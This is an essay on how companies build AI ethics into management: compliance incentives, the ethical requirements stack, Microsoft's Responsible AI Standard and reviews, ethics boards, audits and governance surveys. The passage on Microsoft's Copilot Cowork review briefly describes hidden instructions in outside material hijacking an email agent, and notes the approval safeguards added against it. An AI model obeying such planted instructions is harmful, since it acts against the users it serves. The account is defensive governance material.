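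A manager who thinks of ethics as compliance is likely to stop at the legal minimum, and may even fall short of it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that companies may evade their obligations or treat a fine as a price. The bus company's spreadsheet shows how this could happen. Letting passengers delete their travel history ranked first because it was cheap and reduced the expected fines by €40,000. If the work had cost €50,000, the return would have been −20%, and a manager following the same method would have skipped the work and broken the law. Many companies therefore require every plan to meet legal duties and leave those duties out of the ranking.

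Regulators can make delay more expensive by imposing daily penalties. The European Union has given the Commission's AI Office this power for some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The penalties can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply with a decision. A company that has decided to pay a single fine may reconsider if the total grows each day.

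### Whether a legal duty lasts longer

Supporters of the legal route can accept that the law covers only a minimum and reply that companies must still meet that minimum when money is short. No law prevented Meta or Microsoft from breaking up teams that worked on responsible AI, but a company that must have a data protection officer cannot simply abolish the post to save money. Once Article 17 applies, the CV company will need a quality management system for as long as it provides a high-risk tool, even if its chief executive changes.

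This reply is convincing about whether a company will keep the post and the paperwork, but less convincing about whether it will do the work well. A company can keep its data protection officer but give the officer too little time, or run its quarterly bias test but choose the measure that the tool is most likely to pass. Someone outside the company has to check the work, so the late arrival of national authorities matters as much as the late standards.

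The postponement also shows that legal deadlines can move. A manager who had paid for the CV tool to be ready by August 2026 learned in the last weeks before the deadline that competitors had 16 more months. The next time she asks for money to meet a deadline early, her executives may prefer to wait.

Even so, she can now enter the quarterly bias test in the risk register as the response to a risk of discrimination, name an executive as the risk's owner, and note the new deadline of 2 December 2027, when testing becomes a legal duty for new tools. Anyone who wants to cancel the test before then will have to ask that executive to accept the risk in writing.

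## The ethical requirements stack, from executives to teams

The executive who owns the risk of discrimination in the CV tool still has to get a bias test into a team's list of work and find out when the tool fails. Agbese and colleagues designed the ethical requirements stack for this purpose. They proposed it in 2023, in the same paper as the ten Finnish interviews, and tried out a later version in workshops. A company that uses the stack treats an ethical aim like any other strategic aim and breaks it down into themes, epics, features and stories.

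According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), developers can trace ethical user stories back to a principle and forward to the finished work, but the stories are hard to scale to larger projects. A company with 2,000 stories, unlike a team with 20, needs some way to group them, and the layers of the requirements stack provide one.

### Agile portfolio management

The layers come from research on small software companies. Vähäniitty (2012), in *Towards agile product and portfolio management*, observed that most practical writing on agile development covered one team on one project. Most writing on portfolios assumed that managers could plan development in advance and follow the plan. Neither suited a small company that sold custom work alongside its own product to even out its income, because the same few developers had to divide their time among several kinds of work.

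Vähäniitty, who developed parts of his framework with Kristian Rautiainen, connected business decisions to development through product roadmapping, release planning and portfolio management. In roadmapping, managers decide the product's long-term direction, and in release planning they decide what the next version will contain. He also presented Agilefant, an open-source program in which large items of work contain smaller ones. Managers can see how the work serves their priorities, while teams work out the details of each item shortly before building it.

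In *Supporting Scaling Agile with Portfolio Management*, Rautiainen, von Schantz and Vähäniitty describe how a department of the gambling company Paf introduced portfolio management. Priorities had changed so often that products took a long time to reach the market. The department ranked all its projects in a single list, and the number under way fell from over 200 to 30. At a company like this, a product manager would find it harder to get a bias test onto the list, but developers would be more likely to finish it.

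### The four layers

The researchers published two versions of the stack at the same conference in June 2023. *Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Mohanani and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for a half-day tutorial, outlines a general version. In this version, executives use ethics guidelines to set "strategic" ethical requirements, and middle managers, operational units and teams each turn these into more specific ones. The proposal lists engineers, project managers and researchers as the tutorial's audience, but not executives, although the process starts with them.

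The other version starts from ethical risk because the Finnish executives seemed to agree most about it. It also specifies a document for each layer.

| Layer | Who acts | What they work from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Executives | The company's strategy and the risks it faces | A vision that sets out the main ethical risks |
| Epic | Middle managers | The vision and company policies | A management plan, which can double as a roadmap |
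| Feature | Operational units | The management plan | Assessment reports on the features they deliver |
| Story | Teams | The features | A list or register of the ethical risks in their own project |

Information also returns upward. Teams' registers update the assessment reports, and the reports update the management plan.

Suppose the CV-screening company adopted this version. The executives would include discrimination against applicants in their vision and state how much it matters to the company. Agbese and colleagues suggest expressing this as a percentage contribution to the organisation, but do not explain how to calculate it. A middle manager would write the plan and reserve developers for a quarterly bias test, which would compete with other epics for their time. The operational unit would work out the smallest version of the test worth releasing and assess its risks. While building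 it, the team might discover that too few disabled people had applied for a meaningful comparison, and record this in its register. The unit would include the problem in its next report, and the manager could change the plan to pay for more data.

The main strength of this arrangement is that it gives middle managers a definite job. Many of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed thought someone above them made the important ethical decisions. A manager who has to write a plan and assign developers to it can't easily leave ethics to others.

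The stack is weaker at carrying problems up to executives than at carrying requirements down to teams. At the CV company, an executive owned the entry in the risk register, but in the stack the register belongs to the team. A problem has to pass through an assessment report and a management plan before it reaches the executives, and whoever writes those documents can tone it down. Agbese and colleagues call for synchronisation throughout the stack but don't describe a step at which executives revise their vision. If the team found that the tool could not pass the bias test, the manager could rewrite the plan, but withdrawing the tool might need an executive's decision.

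The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit. The stack does not show managers how to identify ethical requirements. None of the quoted Finnish executives mentioned fairness. If they had used the stack, they might have passed down a vision that omitted it, and every layer below could have done its work properly without anyone testing for bias.

Starting from risk does not solve this, because the executives begin by defining risks to the business. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) starts instead from the relationships between the people involved, which helps to reveal ethical risks that do not correspond to a familiar legal or technical risk. For the CV tool, this would include the applicant, who has no contract with the toolmaker and may not know the tool exists.

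### The published privacy example

In the 2026 version, Agbese and colleagues illustrate the stack with privacy requirements for a fitness-tracking app. The middle column of the table below paraphrases their example, and the last column gives a hypothetical alternative that starts from an ethical aim.

| Layer | Published example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Comply with the GDPR, including ways to give consent and delete data | Nobody uses people's fitness data against them |
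| Epic | Users can withdraw their consent to data collection at any time | Keep the data away from insurers and employers, even if a user has agreed to share it |
| Feature | Easy-to-use consent screens with permission controls | A list of approved recipients, with a block on all others |
| Story | Users can view, change or delete their data at any time | "As a user, I want to see who has received my data so that I can object" |

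The theme in the published example is a legal duty, although the top layer is supposed to hold an ethical principle. The researchers had warned in 2023 that treating ethical requirements as regulation gives an incomplete picture of them. In this example they treat them that way themselves, as the Finnish executives did when they equated AI ethics with the GDPR.

The choice of theme affects all the work below it. The GDPR generally lets a company share health data with an insurer if the user has given valid, explicit consent. A team working under the published theme would therefore have no reason to object to such a deal, but the alternative would require it to refuse. The company would have to obey the GDPR under either theme, but it could treat the law as a condition on every epic and use the theme for something the law does not already require.

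The published example also has a gap between its layers. The app has to stop collecting data on the basis of consent when a user withdraws it, whereas deletion removes data the app has already stored. The story about deletion fits the theme but not the epic or feature directly above it, so a team could finish the story without making any progress on the consent screens. An executive who counted finished stories would then misjudge the epic's progress. The researchers chose one requirement from each layer to illustrate the stack, and their full set may contain the missing links. But they present traceability as one of the stack's main benefits, and a company would need to check that each requirement supports the one above it.

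### 869 requirements for one app

The example came from the two role-playing workshops. Five of the ten researchers who took part specialised in software engineering, four in information systems and one in cyber security. The researchers also gave ChatGPT a description of the app, the ECCOLA cards and the user stories that participants had written, and asked it for ethical requirements. Its first answers were vague, so they told it to keep to each card's theme and then to write actionable requirements instead of user stories.

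ChatGPT produced 620 of the 869 requirements, and people produced the other 249. ChatGPT covered every theme and wrote most about privacy, while people wrote most about communication. People concentrated on themes and epics, and ChatGPT on stories. Agbese and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other, because people supply the strategic aims and ChatGPT many concrete tasks.

The difference may have come partly from the instructions. An actionable requirement is close to a story, and ChatGPT wrote broader requirements, such as "protect user privacy", before the researchers refined their prompts. ChatGPT also worked from stories that people had written, so the two sets of requirements were not independent. If the researchers had asked for strategic aims, its requirements might have belonged to the upper layers instead.

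Both the participants and ChatGPT neglected stakeholder analysis, which means identifying the people a system affects. The participants wrote no user stories for the stakeholder analysis card, and ChatGPT sometimes treated it as an ethical principle rather than as a prompt to identify those people. This omission is serious because a fitness app can affect people who never install it. For example, if most employees in a department share their step counts with their boss, an employee who refuses may have to explain why.

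The seven cards also left out three of the deck's nine themes: fairness, safety and security, and accountability. So the workshops provide little evidence of how the stack would handle a requirement like the CV tool's bias test.

A larger problem is that the workshops did not test how requirements pass from executives to teams. The researchers collected the requirements, then sorted them into layers in a spreadsheet by how abstract they were. Nobody playing an executive wrote a vision for someone playing a manager to interpret, and no team found a problem that changed a plan. The exercise shows that researchers can sort ethical requirements into four layers, but not that the layers help a company carry them out.

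The researchers call this sorting prioritisation, but a very specific requirement may still not be worth building. A team that completed ten of the 869 requirements every two weeks would need more than three years to finish. The researchers also warn that checking ChatGPT's output for irrelevant or invented requirements could strain a development team.

### Drafting requirements with language models

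In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) studied two apps, one that detects fake reviews in Arabic and one that translates Saudi Sign Language. For each app, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on it, using 12 ECCOLA cards on transparency, data and fairness, and wrote down the resulting requirements. They then checked how many of these a language model could find from a short description of the app. This check is more informative than counting the requirements the model writes, because the count is a poor measure of their quality.

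They tried giving the model a single prompt, and separately tried using four copies of it with different roles. One drafted requirements, another checked the wording, a third criticised the draft on ethical grounds, and the last wrote up the result.

| | Fake reviews | Sign language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements from the interview | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Of these, found with a single prompt | 6 | 8 | 14 |
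| Of these, found with four roles | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Further relevant requirements that only the single prompt produced | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Further relevant requirements that only the four roles produced | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The four roles were no better overall at finding the requirements the interviewees had thought of, but they added more that the interviewees had not. Both approaches missed some requirements, including that everyone who took part in collecting the sign-language data must sign a consent form and that the app must log its mistranslations.

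The drafts with four roles were also more precise. They included a 72-hour limit for answering appeals from people whose reviews the system had wrongly flagged as fake. Elsewhere, the model left a marked gap for a person to fill, such as the value for the largest acceptable difference between groups. The gap is safer than the number, because a product manager who reads "72 hours" may assume that someone at the company chose it. Yamani and colleagues had not told the model when to supply a figure and when to leave a gap.

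The comparison is small. Each list of human requirements came from one person in a 30- to 40-minute interview, and the researchers analysed only one model run per app. When they repeated one prompt, the model did not always produce its earlier requirement that the training videos include women wearing hijabs and niqabs. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also long out of date.

General research on requirements supports using language models for drafts but not for final decisions. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) cites a study by Quattrocchi and others in which models wrote user stories that matched people's in coverage and style but were less creative and less varied, regardless of the model's size. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) compares five kinds of requirements work and concludes that how useful models are depends strongly on the task. Newer models would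 probably find more of the 21 requirements, but managers would still have to decide which ones to fund.

### Ethical debt

Agbese and colleagues present the stack as a way to reduce "ethical debt", the counterpart of technical debt. As they define it, a company builds up ethical debt when it postpones ethical concerns, only partly addresses them, or manages them inconsistently. *Foresight for ethical AI* credits the idea to earlier work by Heimo and Holvitie and by Petrozzino.

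A company may not notice ethical debt, because a system can meet all its technical requirements and still leave an ethical concern unaddressed. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021), a review in which six of 21 studies described such debt, adds that developers usually cannot remove it with small changes to the data or code. The World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023), an article by the technology ethics researcher Casey Fiesler, says ethical debt also differs from technical debt in that the people who incur it rarely suffer its consequences.

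This difference matters when a manager decides what to postpone. If developers rush their code, they or their colleagues will spend time fixing it later, so the company has some reason to limit the damage. If the CV company postpones its bias test for a year, most of the harm may fall on women whom the tool wrongly rejects. A manager who treated the two kinds of debt alike would put off the bias test for too long.

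Managers could use the stack to track some of this debt. If they kept each postponed story linked to its theme, they could report each quarter how many were waiting and for how long. They would still miss any concern that nobody had written down. The workshops did not test whether the stack reduces ethical debt, since nobody built or released the app.

### A fair trial of the stack

The stack still needs a test with practising managers, a released product and another method for comparison. There seems to be no published case of a company using it. Agbese and colleagues list longer studies and other kinds of product as future work.

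A company with 12 similar projects could run a reasonable trial by randomly assigning six to use the stack and six to use ECCOLA cards with their ordinary lists of work. Both groups would need equal time for ethics, since extra attention alone might improve results. Before the projects began, independent experts and people affected by the products would list their concerns without knowing which projects would use the stack.

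After a year, researchers would count how many of those concerns had become requirements, how many of those requirements the company had funded, and how many had passed a check in the released product. They could also pick finished stories at random and ask someone outside the team to trace each one up to its theme, and trace the themes down to find any that had produced no finished work. They would also look for cases where a team's register had changed a manager's plan or the executives' vision, and record how many hours all of this took.

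The number of requirements would be a poor measure of success, because a team could double it by asking ChatGPT for more. Twelve projects would be too few to detect a small benefit, and teams in the same company would probably exchange ideas. Even so, a careful account of one company using the stack for a year would be better evidence than the workshops.

### Other ways to link strategy and teams

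For *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (2021), Hussain, Shahin and colleagues worked for 12 months with the IT unit of a large public body that was introducing the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), a popular method for coordinating many agile teams. They looked for places in SAFe where staff could consider human values, rather than designing new layers.

They suggested changes to things the unit already had, such as user stories, stand-up meetings and the role of the product owner, who decides what a team works on next. They also proposed additions such as a "values champion", meetings to discuss values, and attention to values when hiring and training staff. A company that already uses SAFe could adopt these more easily than the stack's four documents. But the unit used only SAFe's simplest configuration, which covers teams and the programmes that coordinate them, so the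 study provides little evidence about portfolio managers or executives, the two groups the stack was meant to involve.

Hussain and colleagues' idea of a value is also broader than an ethical principle. It draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, which includes power and achievement as well as benevolence. A team could therefore serve a human value by helping users get rich, and the company would still have to decide which values deserve ethical priority.

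Ethical requirements can conflict, a problem the stack does not address. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dealing with this. Engineers write values as goals alongside the system's other goals, then turn them into rules that software can check for errors and conflicts before anyone builds the system. The paper demonstrates the method on a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

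In the fitness app, such a conflict could arise if one story let users delete all their data at any time, while another required the app to keep a record of every health warning it had given. These stories could belong to different themes and teams in the stack, and nobody might notice the conflict until a user tried to delete their data. Software could find it earlier if engineers wrote both stories as precise rules, but a manager would still have to decide which story should take priority.

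## Company-wide standards, review bodies and specialist roles

A company with one fitness app can let the manager in charge resolve a conflict between two requirements. In a company with hundreds of AI products, managers would resolve the same conflict in many different ways, so some large companies write one standard for all their teams and appoint people to apply it. Microsoft is a useful example because it has published its standard and reports every year on how its staff apply it.

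### From a principle to a test with users

Microsoft has six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers worked on the second version, which Microsoft released publicly in June 2022.

The standard divides each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, which are steps a team must take. Microsoft (2022) lists five goals under accountability. Teams must assess a system's impact, accept extra oversight if the system could do serious harm, show that it is fit for its purpose, manage its data properly, and make sure people can oversee and control it.

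None of the quoted Finnish executives mentioned human oversight, so the last goal shows what they might have had to fund. The table paraphrases that goal's requirements and applies them to the hypothetical CV-screening tool.

| What the team must do | What this could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Name the people who will oversee the system and record their duties | Recruiters, who decide whom to interview, and their manager |
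| Design what those people need in order to interpret the system, overrule it, and avoid relying on it too much | A button that reverses a rejection, and a reminder that the ranking can be wrong |
| Define a test of whether they can do this in realistic conditions | Recruiters receive 50 CVs, including ten good ones that the tool has wrongly rejected |
| Set criteria for release | Recruiters must rescue at least eight of the ten |
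| Run the test on a nearly finished version and record the results | They rescue six |
| If the system misses a criterion, agree on a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap | Recruiters read every rejected CV in full until the next version |

A tester can carry out most of this, and the test covers recruiters' behaviour as well as the software's. But under the last row, a team that misses its own criterion only has to consult the reviewers and write a plan. The requirement does not forbid the release or set a deadline for closing the gap.

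Under the fairness goal on quality of service, each team similarly decides how large a difference in performance between groups it will accept, for example in how well a speech system understands different accents. The team must consider groups defined by a single factor and groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women. If a difference above the target remains, the team must record any justifiable reasons for it and publish information about it for customers.

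This leniency has some advantages. If a missed criterion always stopped a release, the product manager of the CV tool would have a reason to set a lower target, such as five rescued CVs out of ten instead of eight. Reviewers can also use the documented plan to decide what to ask about next time. But a company in a hurry could leave the same criterion unmet in release after release.

### Who signs off

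The main evidence is an impact assessment, which the team starts while defining the product. For each intended use, the team lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to each. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

Under the 2022 text, each part of Microsoft chooses reviewers through its own compliance process. This puts the decision close to people who understand the product but may also want it to sell. Microsoft therefore requires teams to report some systems, known as sensitive uses, to its central Office of Responsible AI.

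A system counts as a sensitive use if its foreseeable use or misuse could greatly affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that decides who gets a job interview would almost certainly meet the first condition. The ticketing app's discount pass would probably meet none of the conditions, so a reviewer within the product's own division would decide whether the passengers' embarrassment mattered.

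### The current version

Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard, and more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). One chapter now covers AI that the company develops, and another covers AI from other companies that it uses. The chapter for developers has separate requirements for models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications.

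The new standard also separates core requirements, which always apply, from requirements for particular situations. One set covers chatbots that hold open-ended personal conversations and remember them. Developers must use techniques that prevent these chatbots from behaving like human beings and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft can revise these rules without reopening the rest of the standard. The report mainly explains the new structure, so the 2022 text is still the better guide to how individual requirements are worded.

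In September 2026, Microsoft also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, but *THE Journal* reported that developers were not yet using it in training.

### The reviewers' workload

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Its members are vice-presidents from across the business, and leaders in each division carry out its policies. Below them, "champions" in the product groups help teams apply the standard from day to day. A committee of the board of directors also follows the programme.

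This gives middle managers a place in the process, as the ethical requirements stack was meant to do, but it uses existing managers and meetings instead of four new documents. It also spreads responsibility widely. Microsoft describes no single team as solely responsible for getting the company to adopt responsible AI, so much depends on whether each division's leaders take their part seriously.

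Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about ten every working day. Reviewers could not examine each one at length, so employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements that fit its level of risk. A team that misunderstands a question, or answers it optimistically, could be given too few requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

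The central office handled more than 450 sensitive uses in the same period. One was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Reviewers identified several risks, including instructions hidden in outside material that could hijack the agent. The developers made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. They also made it refuse to assess the performance of individual employees.

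Another was Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own records. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft first released it only to selected adults in the United States, the population it had studied in its user research.

In a third example, a team accepted a worse product for an ethical reason. Developers of an image generator found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though the user hadn't asked for children. They made the filter more sensitive to make such pictures less likely in worrying contexts, knowing that it would also block some harmless images.

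Microsoft chose these cases itself, and all the products reached the market. Its account of the reviews gives the number of submissions but not the number of products that reviewers refused or delayed. The cases suggest that a review can improve a product without stopping it, but outsiders cannot tell how often Microsoft's reviewers refuse a product or what happens when they do.

### Boards without a veto

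Some companies refer hard cases to an ethics board, whose members may come from inside or outside the company. A board can compare products from different divisions and include people no single project could afford, such as philosophers or disability campaigners. Its influence depends on whether managers may proceed against its advice.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards the company needs before releasing its most capable models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

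The framework focuses on severe risks from powerful models, while Microsoft's standard also covers everyday matters such as whether a product works equally well for different groups. To do its job, the advisory group doesn't have to consider how a CV tool built on one of OpenAI's models treats applicants.

When executives ignore an ethics board, its members may resign, as happened at Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns. In 2022 Axon's outside AI ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

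The board had some influence because its members could embarrass Axon by leaving. But they could do so only once, and only because the public knew who they were. An employee on an internal board who resigns in protest may attract no attention.

Defenders of advisory boards usually argue that executives should make the final decision because they answer for the whole company. Advisers may also speak more freely if they are not solely responsible for deciding what happens to a product. Leaving the decision to executives is reasonable if they have to explain why they reject advice. Otherwise they can praise the advisory board's independence while ignoring what it recommends. A company could require executives to give the board of directors written reasons for each rejection, and publish the number of rejections each year.

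### When the review takes place

A review gate is a point a project cannot pass without approval. Many companies put the gate just before release, when there is a finished product to examine. By then the team may have promised customers a date, and changing the basic design would waste months of work. Nahar and colleagues saw the same problem with one team's responsible AI templates.

Suppose a reviewer objects to the CV tool's use of employment gaps because this disadvantages people who stopped work to care for children. Before development, the team could easily leave that information out. A week before launch, it would have to retrain the tool and repeat its tests, so the reviewer would be under pressure to accept a warning in the user manual instead.

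Microsoft addresses this problem by requiring approval before development. But at that point reviewers see only a plan, and the team may not yet know how its system will behave. Reviewers need to look again once there is something to test, so the 2022 standard also requires another review of the impact assessment before each release stage.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to the public. A capable model used by staff may have access to the company's code and private messages, yet companies often treat use by their own employees as a harmless trial.

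In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already proposed an even earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

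An ordinary software company can borrow the practice of requiring approval before limited use. If the CV company lets one customer try an early version, real applicants may lose interviews during the trial. A review held just before general release would be too late for them.

Each gate takes up reviewers' time and delays products that may be harmless. Sorting products by risk, as Microsoft does, reduces both problems. It also gives teams a reason to describe their product as low-risk, so somebody needs to check a sample of the products that received only a light review.

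### What an audit can establish

An audit compares what a company does with what its rules require. In a study published in 2022, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI against ethical principles. Earlier writing on such audits had focused on metrics and ways of displaying results.

Mökander and Floridi concluded that the main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation. AstraZeneca had to decide what the audit should cover and get decentralised parts of the company to work to the same standards. It also had to explain the audit to staff, persuade them to change how they worked, and find a way to measure actual outcomes.

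The result of an audit can depend on which systems it covers. If the CV company audits only systems that it calls AI, a team that ranks applicants with a simple formula might avoid review, even though the applicants it rejects are no better off. If the company audits all software involved in hiring decisions, the auditors may have too little time to examine any of it closely.

Measuring outcomes is harder. An auditor can confirm that every team completed an impact assessment without learning whether any applicant received fairer treatment. To find out, the company would have to follow the tool's decisions over time and compare them with decisions made before the audit, or with those of similar products not yet audited.

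The study covers only AstraZeneca, and drug companies are used to inspections, so a software company might find an audit more disruptive. AstraZeneca also supported Mökander's doctoral research with a studentship. But a year of observation gave the researchers a chance to see problems that managers might not have mentioned in an hour's interview. The study is better evidence about what makes an audit difficult than about whether audits make AI more ethical.

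Internal auditors know the company's systems and can ask for documents without negotiating access, but their careers depend on its executives. Outsiders are more independent but usually see less. OpenAI has tried to combine inside access with independence. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

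Outside assessors who work inside a company can examine far more than a published report would show them. But the company can decline to renew the pilot that brought them in. The rules on publishing their findings therefore matter, because a critical finding puts little pressure on executives if nobody outside the company may read it.

### Ethics owners

These arrangements work only if somebody chases missing forms, explains the standard to new teams, and tells product managers when their release criteria are too weak. In a 2019 article on Silicon Valley, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called the people with this job "ethics owners".

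They argued that three beliefs common in the industry limit what ethics owners can do. The first is that talented engineers earned their position and can work out ethical questions for themselves. The second is that every problem has a technical solution. The third, which one of the Finnish consultants shared, is that a company can be ethical only as far as the market allows. A company with these beliefs will probably be more receptive to a toolkit for measuring bias than to a question about whether it should sell the product.

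In a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society, Moss and Metcalf described how ethics owners handled dilemmas with the ordinary tools and structures of technology management. Using these tools, like using a risk register, makes ethics work easier for colleagues to accept. But a concern that does not fit them may be lost, and an ethics owner who prevents a harm has little to show for it in a performance review.

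### The growth of specialist posts

Deng and colleagues found in their review that these jobs have since become more common. In the earlier studies, ethical work usually depended on individual volunteers. Some developers discovered bias by accident, and others began a fairness assessment after an informal conversation at work. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated engineers, data scientists, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts.

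The work has also become more routine. Fairness specialists had built standard testing procedures, and some developers described such tests as a habit, especially where their employer supported them. In a few companies, good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets. User researchers and programme managers often coordinated the work between engineers and other staff, so some middle managers had a larger role than the Finnish interviews suggested.

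The review is stronger evidence that these jobs exist than of how many there are. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and researchers could find and interview people in responsible AI jobs once companies had created those jobs. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well, but their employer has an interest in how it is portrayed.

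Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that organisations often required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues also found that companies were often unclear about who was responsible for the documentation, and that some employees feared it was becoming a compliance exercise.

Having a specialist can also lead everyone else to stop looking for ethical problems, as some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed seemed to have done. A company can reduce this risk by making the product manager responsible for the requirement and the specialist responsible for advice, so that neither can assume the other has finished the job.

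For a study published in 2021, Ibáñez and Olmeda held 22 interviews and two focus groups to find out how companies were applying AI ethics. They grouped the practices they heard about under principles, privacy, explainability and fairness, and the interviewees also raised questions of accountability and governance. Ibáñez and Olmeda recommended a specific code of ethics, training, attention to an algorithm's whole life cycle, and regulation for particular sectors.

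A small company could adopt the first three without an ethics board or a new department. The founder of a ten-person firm might review each product herself, with an outside adviser for difficult cases. The study describes what people said their companies did before generative AI became widespread. It did not test which arrangement produced better products.

### A team lost in a reorganisation

Specialists can also lose their jobs. Microsoft's Ethics & Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products. The technology newsletter *Platformer* reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and Microsoft closed it the following March during wider job cuts. Former members told *Platformer* they had worked on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's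 products, which the company was then doing rapidly.

Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI, and pointed to its Office of Responsible AI and to staff in its product teams. Later events partly support this defence. The office survived, and Microsoft has since rebuilt its standard and now reviews thousands of products a year. Closing one team therefore does not prove that a company has given up on ethics.

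The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, while Ethics & Society had helped teams work out what the rules meant for a particular design. Moving such specialists into product teams puts them closer to the decisions, and they may hear of a problem months before a central reviewer would. But they may also report to the manager whose launch they would have to delay. A company that makes this change could let the specialists take concerns directly to the central office and give that office a say in their pay and promotion.

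## How many companies have done it, and how that is measured

Microsoft publishes the number of AI products it reviews each year, but few others do, so estimates of how many companies have built AI ethics into their management come mostly from surveys of executives. Survey sponsors often use "AI governance", the usual term for how an organisation directs and controls its AI, to cover four different things.

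| What a company may have | Example from the CV-screening company |
|---|---|
| A policy | A document says that the company's AI should be fair |
| An accountable executive | The chief risk officer answers for discrimination by the tool |
| A binding requirement | No version goes on sale until it passes the bias test |
| A changed decision | The tool fails the test, and the company postpones the release |

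A company can have any of these without the one below it in the table. It can also change a decision without having a policy, for instance when a developer talks a manager out of a feature.

### A baseline from 2020

*The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. The sample included 111 Finnish companies and 53 American ones. The researchers collected most of the answers face to face and bought the American answers through an online survey service.

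The researchers asked companies about their working practices rather than their policies. About half (48%) had a fallback plan for unexpected behaviour, which the EU guidelines ask for, and 43% said they could trace decisions back to individuals. The researchers doubted the 43% figure because many of those companies described practices that did not support it. Asked about liability, 39% of respondents gave no answer or said they did not know. Just over half of the companies (51%) thought nobody could misuse their system.

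Companies that built AI answered much like those that did not. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that AI ethics was still at an early stage and that the guidelines apparently had no notable effect on practice. This evidence is indirect, and the EU guidelines were only about a year old when the article appeared. The survey also did not cover fairness. It is still a useful baseline because it covered software companies specifically, including those that did not build AI.

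### Companies with a policy

In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of 202 senior AI executives at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but EY (2026) concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment.

Policies are also common in a broader sample. Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed business leaders in many industries and regions, though not in China, for the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share who said their organisation had no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

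ISACA, an association for IT professionals, found far fewer policies in Europe. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*, only 31% of the organisations ISACA surveyed had a formal, comprehensive one. The figure is probably lower partly because it counts only comprehensive policies. ISACA also surveyed IT and business professionals, some of whom may not have known about a policy their executives had approved.

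Surveys of executives can also give lower figures when the question is stricter. In spring 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries and found that a third of companies had protocols covering every part of EY's responsible AI framework. A company with a good framework of its own could fall outside that third.

### Companies with an accountable executive

In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% of executives surveyed in Europe and the Middle East said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said this included a board committee devoted to AI. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the research firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000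 employees.

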